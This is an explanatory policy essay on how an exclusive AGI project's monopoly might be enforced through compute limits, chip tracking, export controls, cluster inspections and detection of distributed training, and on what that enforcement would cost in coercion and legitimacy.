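# What it would take to enforce a monopoly on building AGI, and what that enforcement would cost in legitimacy

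## What an exclusive AGI project is and whom it would have to stop

An exclusive AGI project is a national or international organisation that alone may develop artificial intelligence beyond a set level. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Researchers and policy writers have proposed several such projects since 2023, usually because they expect that companies and states racing to build AGI would neglect safety. Any such project would also need an enforcement apparatus of laws, agencies, inspectors, surveillance and force to stop everyone else from building AGI. The proposals tend to devote fewer pages to this apparatus than to the project itself.

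### What an enforcer would have to control

Almost all current AI uses neural networks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a neural network as a set of billions or trillions of numbers that together perform a task well. These numbers are the model's weights. Developers find them by training the network. A computer runs it on data, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, while running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer. Anyone who has the file of finished weights can copy it.

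Enforcement plans therefore concentrate on training, the stage that needs the most equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments will have to police inference too, probably with more invasive controls than those on training.

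Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is what an inspector can count. Training runs are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Chips are measured in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs just under 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, Scher and colleagues calculate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and one of 10^24 FLOP two years.

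The worry is about what a model can do, but the proposed limits count the operations used to train it, partly because nobody agrees on what AGI is. Aguirre defines it as high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. The bigger problem is that no inspector can apply either definition to a model that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting FLOP because no one can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. In practice, then, an AGI monopoly would be a monopoly on large training runs, and it would hold only as long as AGI needs them.

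### How exclusive the main proposals are

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most complete monopoly. A treaty would set up one highly secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Training above a compute limit, with 10^24 FLOP suggested, would be illegal everywhere else. Work on narrow systems such as medical imaging would continue as before. MAGIC would start by matching existing capabilities in a provably safe form, and would pause if it could not. Member states would share the benefits.

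To enforce the ban, the paper proposes that members would order cloud companies to refuse oversized training runs, would keep a directory of chips, and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty or in breach of it. It explicitly does not address the legislative strategies and rules a ban would need, or whether a ban is politically feasible. It sets out no penalties for a firm that trains in secret. For a state that refuses to join, it proposes only shared benefits as an inducement and export controls as a punishment.

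A national project could become exclusive without any ban on other projects. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a US government project that takes up so much of the necessary compute that frontier training elsewhere becomes impossible in practice, even though the companies stay privately owned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a successful US project would probably have to absorb friendly AI projects and block adversaries. Calls for public ownership have also reached the general press, as in Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Public ownership alone would not create a monopoly, though, because a state could own four laboratories and let them compete.

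Projects run by an alliance fall between the national and global versions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, on the grounds that other states would see a purely national project as a threat to their security and sovereignty. The allied project's secrets would be harder to protect than a national project's, though easier than a corporate project's. Members of the project in Forethought's 2026 note would ban frontier training outside it, while the single Western project that Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines would leave China free to compete.

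### The MIRI draft agreement

A November 2025 paper by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty would ban everyone, including any exclusive project, from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and his co-authors want development to halt before anyone reaches AGI that could automate AI research. The draft is still relevant to a monopoly because it specifies enforcement in unusual detail, and an exclusive project would also have to stop most of the people the treaty would stop.

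The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council on which each holds a veto. Below the council, a technical body would run the controls:

- **Training.** No one could carry out a run above 10^24 FLOP, or further train an existing model with more than 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.
- **Chips.** States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards.
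- **Research.** States would prohibit or supervise work that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, and would set up domestic agencies to enforce this.
- **Violations.** MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists inspections at short notice, protection for whistleblowers, sanctions, asset restrictions and, when other means fail or in an emergency, targeted cyber or military action.

The treaty's definitions count any unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. An enforcer would not have to prove intent, which makes the rule easier to apply and harsher on anyone who breaks it by mistake. The treaty would also restrict states that don't join, because only parties could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

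Turning this ban into a monopoly would make enforcement harder in some ways. Governments would have to accept that someone else may build what they are forbidden to build. The project would also produce weights worth stealing, and a thief who had them would not need a training run. But moving from the ban to a monopoly would be a short step, because the enforcement apparatus would already be in place. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that everyone outside such a project would remain restricted.

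### Whom each scope would have to stop

How many people an enforcer has to stop depends on how far the exclusivity is meant to reach.

| Who must stop | One country | One alliance | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firms | Every frontier developer at home joins the project or stops | The same in each member state | The same in every state |
| Open-weight developers | Domestic ones only; foreign models remain a download away | Those in member states; Chinese releases continue | All of them; weights already public stay public |
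| Allied states | Outside the project's law; the enforcer can only press or persuade them | Members give up rival projects by treaty | Bound like every other state |
| Rival states | Beyond reach, except through export controls, sabotage or force | The same, unless they accept terms | Must consent or give way to pressure, up to force |
| Small groups | Those at home with enough chips | Those in member states | Those everywhere, including in states that never signed |

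The firms are at least easy to count, because there are few of them even worldwide. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. An American project would thus have to absorb or stop these four leading American companies and a few more behind them. A worldwide project would also have to absorb or stop Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and other Chinese developers.

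Open-weight developers pose a different problem because they publish their weights for anyone to download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures probably understate the lag, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag is longer on cybersecurity tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed the leading open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

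So if a national project stopped only its own country's firms and then paused to work on safety, freely downloadable models would probably reach its level within three to seven months if the present pace held. But according to Tom's Hardware, tighter American rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months. Many observers credit distillation for much of China's recent progress, though several of the laboratories deny it. If the observers are right, an exclusive project that published nothing would slow its pursuers, because they could no longer train on its models' outputs.

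Stopping open-weight developers would also deprive users of their models. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found nearly all the strongest open models are Chinese. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but the reaction to events later that month suggests that companies do depend on these models. The White House hinted at barring American companies from using Chinese models, and within days 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models.

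No one can recall model weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit that the MAGIC paper had suggested less than two years earlier. Many of those models have openly available weights. The MIRI draft does not try to stop people from using them and forbids only large amounts of further training.

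Enforcing the monopoly against states gains the enforcer time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An exclusive project that kept moving could hold its lead for longer. But the main argument for exclusivity is that it lets the project slow down, and how long it can do that depends on how soon its nearest unrestrained rival would catch up.

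Small groups barely matter at present. Sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC cites a 2023 estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that probably around 30 actors worldwide could assemble enough chips for a leading model. Small groups will matter more over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the university laboratory could produce it in a week. An enforcer would then have to watch thousands of small clusters or stop the research that drives the trend.

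### Coercion and legitimacy

Coercion means getting people, firms or states to comply by penalty, compulsion or force, or by the threat of them. A government coerces the owners of an AI company if it threatens them with prison to make them sell, but not if it buys the company at a price they gladly accept. A national project that takes up most of the compute leaves its rivals equally unable to train whether it outbids them for chips or requisitions the chips, but only requisitioning is coercive, because it forces the owners to give up their chips.

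Legitimacy can mean the right to rule (the normative sense) or the belief among the ruled that this right exists (the sociological sense). MIRI's Executive Council could have the second without the first. Other governments might accept an American and Chinese veto over their AI industries because they fear superintelligence more than they resent the arrangement, and the council would then have sociological legitimacy. Widespread obedience would not settle the normative question of whether two states have any right to decide this for everyone else.

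The case for an exclusive AGI project depends on how much coercion its exclusivity needs and whether the enforcer becomes a greater problem than the one it was set up to solve. Scher and colleagues concede that centralised chips, monitored training runs and tracked researchers could all serve authoritarian abuse. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, whereas under their treaty no one would build one. Backers of an exclusive project cannot make this argument, because their project would go on to build the technology while the enforcement apparatus protected it.

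## Tracking AI chips and moving them into monitored data centres

An enforcer that limits training runs has to know where the chips are and what their owners do with them. Articles IV to VII of the MIRI draft treaty cover chips from the factory to the data centre. The United States already controls parts of this supply chain to keep advanced chips out of China, and its record gives some idea of how well a stricter system would work.

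### Chipmakers and their suppliers

Control is easiest at the factory, because very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Scher and colleagues describe the bottlenecks. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. That memory helps an inspector tell an AI chip from a phone chip. The main gap in this control is China, which has a growing supply chain of its own.

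Under Article VI, monitors would track each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until it is installed in a declared site. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States in the agreement could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The draft is stricter about equipment because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave, whereas chips last only a few years. States outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

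Scher and colleagues mention a simpler fallback, banning all production of new AI chips. An exclusive project could hardly use it, because the project would need new chips itself.

At this step chipmakers and toolmakers lose customers, and states that never signed the treaty lose supplies. Taiwan's position would be especially awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities, but a council on which Beijing holds a veto would then oversee its chip industry.

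The US Congress is trying something similar with American allies through the Match Act, which would press them to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment destined for China (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would bear much of the cost. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. The bill has American officials negotiate with the allies first, then directs the administration to impose the controls on foreign companies anyway. An earlier version banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened that provision to allow servicing with American permission.

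### Export licences and smuggling

US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times in two years. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and no one ever enforced it. It also relaxed some controls on sales to China and allowed case-by-case sales to Chinese customers of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line.

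US controls on AI chips tightened again in late 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The three are the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track their products. Nvidia had by then stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

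These reversals matter because a monopoly might have to last for decades, and chips that a government lets out while its policy is lenient keep working after the policy tightens.

Court records cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, so they can't show the total, but the known cases are large. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a California computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Lui allegedly told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which they could then be exported without a licence, and used freight forwarders to send them on to China. One order, for 27 servers with H100 chips, cost about $7.6 million. The packing list showed a shipment to Kuala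 Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

If those were standard eight-chip servers, the order contained 216 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under two months. Such a run wouldn't produce AGI with present methods, since dozens of existing models took more compute, but it would break the MIRI limit. The order was a small part of one defendant's alleged business.

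In another case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. He pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that nine people faced indictment in Taiwan the month before Lui's arrest, over exports of Nvidia's newer B300. Nvidia calls smuggling "a losing proposition" and points to prosecutions it has helped make possible. But the authorities arrested Lui about two years after most of the alleged shipments. A buyer could have trained several models in that time, and convicting the seller does not bring back the chips. Controls this leaky can still slow a rival down, but they are much less useful to an enforcer who has to stop every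 forbidden training run.

Licences also burden buyers who have not smuggled anything. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a Malaysian company now needs permission for chips that an American company operating in Malaysia can mostly get without a licence if the exporter files reports.

### Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch diversion sooner. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip itself. Signals are the strictest option. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within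 150 kilometres of the server.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but had never put that in writing. Nvidia then weakened the industry's objection by announcing, around the start of December, that customers outside the US who rent out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for American audits.

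Tracking is feasible if the chip's owner cooperates, but an owner who wants to hide a chip can disconnect it or refuse to run the tracking software. Investigators would have reason to look for a chip that stopped reporting, but they would have only its last known location. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it is computing.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them from a data centre abroad. US controls used to apply mainly to shipments of hardware, but the November rule extends them to renting. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries.

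The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP, which for AI chips is the speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,840. The rule's limit of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. Working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. A Chinese company could stay within the American limit and still complete a run that the MIRI draft would ban. The American limit has a different aim, which is to hold back the most advanced models.

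National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that leaves most of the policing to private companies. The data centre has to find out who owns its customers, directly or through intermediaries. The chip exporter is expected to keep records of those checks, and if the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers chips that a data centre installed long ago, if it later rents them to a restricted customer. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

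Chinese companies lose access to rented computing power, and data centres in third countries lose Chinese customers. Some other companies lose out because of where they are based. Israeli chip designers, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those without prior approval.

The November rule is based on where a customer has its headquarters, but enforcing an AGI monopoly would also require stopping American start-ups from renting enough chips for a forbidden training run. Cloud providers would have to check the size and purpose of each customer's work. They would also have to share what they find with competitors, because a customer could split its work among several providers without any of them seeing anything unusual.

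### Finding and moving existing chips

Tracking new chips does nothing about those already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so existing chips matter even though new production will soon outnumber them. To bring existing chips under monitoring, Article V sets the 120-day deadline for moving clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. States would also register each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number, and update the register every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get approval for it. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

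The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed perform 16 × 2 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of 16 would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level that the treaty bans. At 16-bit precision both times would double.

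The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters. The middle column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard such sites are to find. The times assume every cluster runs at half its peak speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
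| 100 | Possibly quite hard below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

Large sites are easy to find from their buildings and electricity use, and the press has already reported many of them. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. A hundred need only 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Satellite images and power records are little help in finding a site that small, so finding one takes police work. Scher and colleagues suggest mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres, and criminal investigations where someone seems to be hiding chips.

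Clusters of about a hundred to a thousand chips are hard to police because they could break the 10^24 limit within weeks or months, and foreign intelligence agencies could easily miss them. Domestic police are the most likely to find them, but that helps only if their government wants the clusters found. The Lui case suggests that a few hundred chips can also cross borders on false paperwork.

Scher and colleagues think the authorities could locate the large sites in days or weeks. Moving chips would take longer, because the declared facilities might need new buildings. They also consider staged deadlines, with 10 days to declare sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would be more realistic for the inspectors but would give anyone with a smaller cluster more time to hide it.

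What an owner loses depends on the cluster's size. A large data centre could stay in place under private ownership, but its operator would have to admit inspectors and give up forbidden work. The authorities might move a small cluster into a larger facility and let its owner use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. That seems to understate the loss, because cloud customers chose the arrangement, while some owners bought their own chips precisely so that no one else could see their data or switch off their machines.

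In the United States, the government could also take chips for public use under the Fifth Amendment if it paid the owners just compensation. A university laboratory might get back what it paid for its 16 H100s, but it would be harder to compensate a start-up for the product it could no longer develop. Payment makes a seizure fairer, but it is still coercion if the owner can't refuse. Owners would have a further grievance if the government gave their chips to the exclusive project, because they would have been forced to equip the only organisation allowed to build AGI.

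### Checking what the chips compute

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to make sure no one uses them for a forbidden run. A developer seeking the American and Chinese inspectors' approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it needs, and could use only methods on an approved list. Under a monopoly, these inspectors might work for the governments that run the exclusive project, in which case developers would be showing their trade secrets to their only licensed rival.

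A dishonest operator would not declare its run, so Article VII provides for continuous checks on all large clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how these checks could work. It groups the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three layers rely on hardware and three on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

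Two of the hardware layers could work with today's chips, because the equipment sits outside them:

- **Sensors.** A verifier measures the power that a data centre's chips draw, estimates how much computing they are doing, and checks whether the declared jobs account for it. It then reruns random pieces of those jobs on chips it trusts and compares the results. The weak point is that an operator might forge records of a job that never ran, and the tests for catching this are unfinished.
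- **Network taps.** A device logs a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. A hidden training run should produce traffic that does not match the declared work. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest would need newly designed hardware around them.

Both sides would have to trust these devices. An operator would fear that a sensor might also spy on its work, and a verifier would fear that the operator might tamper with the sensor. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides can inspect, with both sides also taking apart a random sample of the devices. The researchers concede that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

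Scher and colleagues point out a cruder method, in which an inspector replaces the fast network cables between chips with slow ones. The owner could still run existing models but not train new ones, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. This works on today's chips, for as long as training needs those faster connections.

The remaining layer uses the chip itself. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could sign a record of which code and data had produced a given model, and the operator could not quietly delete it. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the underlying security features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of chips will withstand a determined attack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel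 security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing ideal on-chip controls, good enough to use against a state that cheats secretly, would take two to five years.

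The MIRI draft moves the chips only because remote monitoring is not yet reliable. Until it is, inspectors have to be on site, and if they cannot tell what a cluster is doing, Article VII requires its owner to switch it off. Permanent on-site inspection has a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, but there are far more AI clusters than reactors. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a cluster of 200 would be subject to the MIRI limits but smaller than the sites those methods are meant for.

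A more ambitious design would build enforcement into the hardware. A chip could block any work that the verifier had not approved, or slow down unless it regularly received a new digital licence. Even a hidden cluster would then be useless for forbidden training, unless its owner could break the lock. But whoever issued the licences could shut down any data centre that depended on them, including one that had broken no rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve each shutdown, or that the verifier should see every licence request without being able to refuse it.

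## Detecting small and distributed training runs

The MIRI limits leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored because clusters that small are too slow to be much of a threat. That exemption becomes riskier as training methods improve. Developers can also join many small clusters into one training run over the internet. Better training methods and distributed runs both increase the number of people an enforcer has to watch.

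### How fast the limit would have to fall

Suppose algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of g each year. If the right limit today is 16 chips, the right limit after t years is 16/g^t chips, which falls to a single chip after ln 16 / ln g years.

Researchers disagree widely about g. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3. It uses models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. For each of several capability levels, it measures how fast the record for the least compute used to reach that level has fallen. The median result is 16, and an average that weights the levels by the author's judgement is 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver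 of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that g is between 2 and 50.

| Yearly factor g | Origin of the figure | Years until the limit reaches one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.5 |
| 6 | An intermediate value, for comparison | 1.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.2 |
| 16 | MIRI's median, 2023–2025 | 1.0 |
| 60 | MIRI's weighted average | 0.7 |

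These times depend on research continuing and its results reaching the owners of small clusters. They also depend on the dangerous level of capability staying fixed, although better defences could raise it. Faster chips don't affect the calculation, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents, but they would let an owner fit the same power into fewer machines.

These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that some trend lines are based on only a few models, and that one critic thinks Epoch's own earlier figure could be up to nine times too high. Progress may also help small clusters less than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 by removing them and measuring the loss. In small training runs, the innovations could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency over the period,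 compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated. Much of the difference appeared only in larger runs. Epoch AI converts the result to an efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year for a run of 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in about ten weeks. At that rate, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one in three and a half years. But the study leaves out gains from better data and from the later stages of training, so the true time is probably shorter.

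Even the slow estimates would give the enforcer far more places to monitor within a few years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these may have nothing to do with AI, but the enforcer would have to check. If the limit were one chip, which costs about $30,000, the enforcer would have to watch small businesses and some private individuals.

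### Training one model in many places

Distributed training spreads a single run over chips in separate places. Large companies already do this to avoid drawing too much power at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Sites that large are easy to find however far apart they are. An enforcer would have more difficulty with what Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and no central organisation controls the run.

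In the most common method of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites repeatedly combine what their copies have learned. Ordinary training combines the copies after every small batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 batches, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough, but training becomes less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one.

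At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet came from three start-ups, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research. They had 8 to 40 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI puts that at about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The early ones also scored worse than conventionally trained models of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues doubt this shows much about the method's potential.

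These runs are small by frontier standards, but under the MIRI draft they would all need inspectors' approval. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found, run by Covenant AI, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed it would pass the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. An enforcer applying the MIRI limits would have to shut down existing, legal networks.

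The compute used in such runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect that, because it doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how far they could get:

- **Folding@home**, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could complete a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about the scale of GPT-4.
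- **Bitcoin** runs on equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

On this basis, the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The upper figure seems optimistic, because Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines and a network training a free model might not. Kryś and colleagues also warn that AI training is very different from protein simulation.

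MIRI, however, reports from a more recent simulation that distributed training on hardware too small to trigger monitoring could exceed every compute limit that governments have set or researchers have proposed. Passing 10^26 FLOP would take just under $4 billion of hardware, which only a state or a large company could afford, but lower limits would cost less to evade. Both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed training, including a 2026 paper on a technique called Decoupled DiLoCo (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

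According to Kryś and colleagues, the people who build decentralised networks want to counterbalance the dominance of the largest AI companies. Some also want to train on private data without sharing it. An exclusive project would give them more reason to continue, and its enforcer would have to treat them as offenders.

### What each signal can reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, preventing misuse of monitored chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because small sites leave few traces. The table lists the main signals an enforcer could use.

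| Signal | Size of run it can reveal | Whose affairs it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | Owners of large buildings in any country |
| Electricity records | About 10,000 H100s; smaller sites are harder to tell from other businesses | Business customers, and households if the limit falls to a few chips |
| Sales records | Any size if the sale left a record, but not the chips' location | Everyone who buys or resells AI chips |
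| Network traffic | Uncertain; depends on how the sites communicate | Cloud customers and internet users |
| Informants | Any size if someone involved is willing to talk | Colleagues, employers and sometimes friends |
| Intelligence agencies | Unknown to the public | Suspects and the people they communicate with |

Satellites are the least intrusive of these, since they capture only the outside of buildings and need no one's cooperation. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all the smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling towers or chillers, while a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure of 10,000 chips comes from this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they don't think anyone can rule out undiscovered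 clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners are hiding them.

Ownership records account for more AI chips than pictures do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had located contained only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for thousands of clusters above the MIRI limit.

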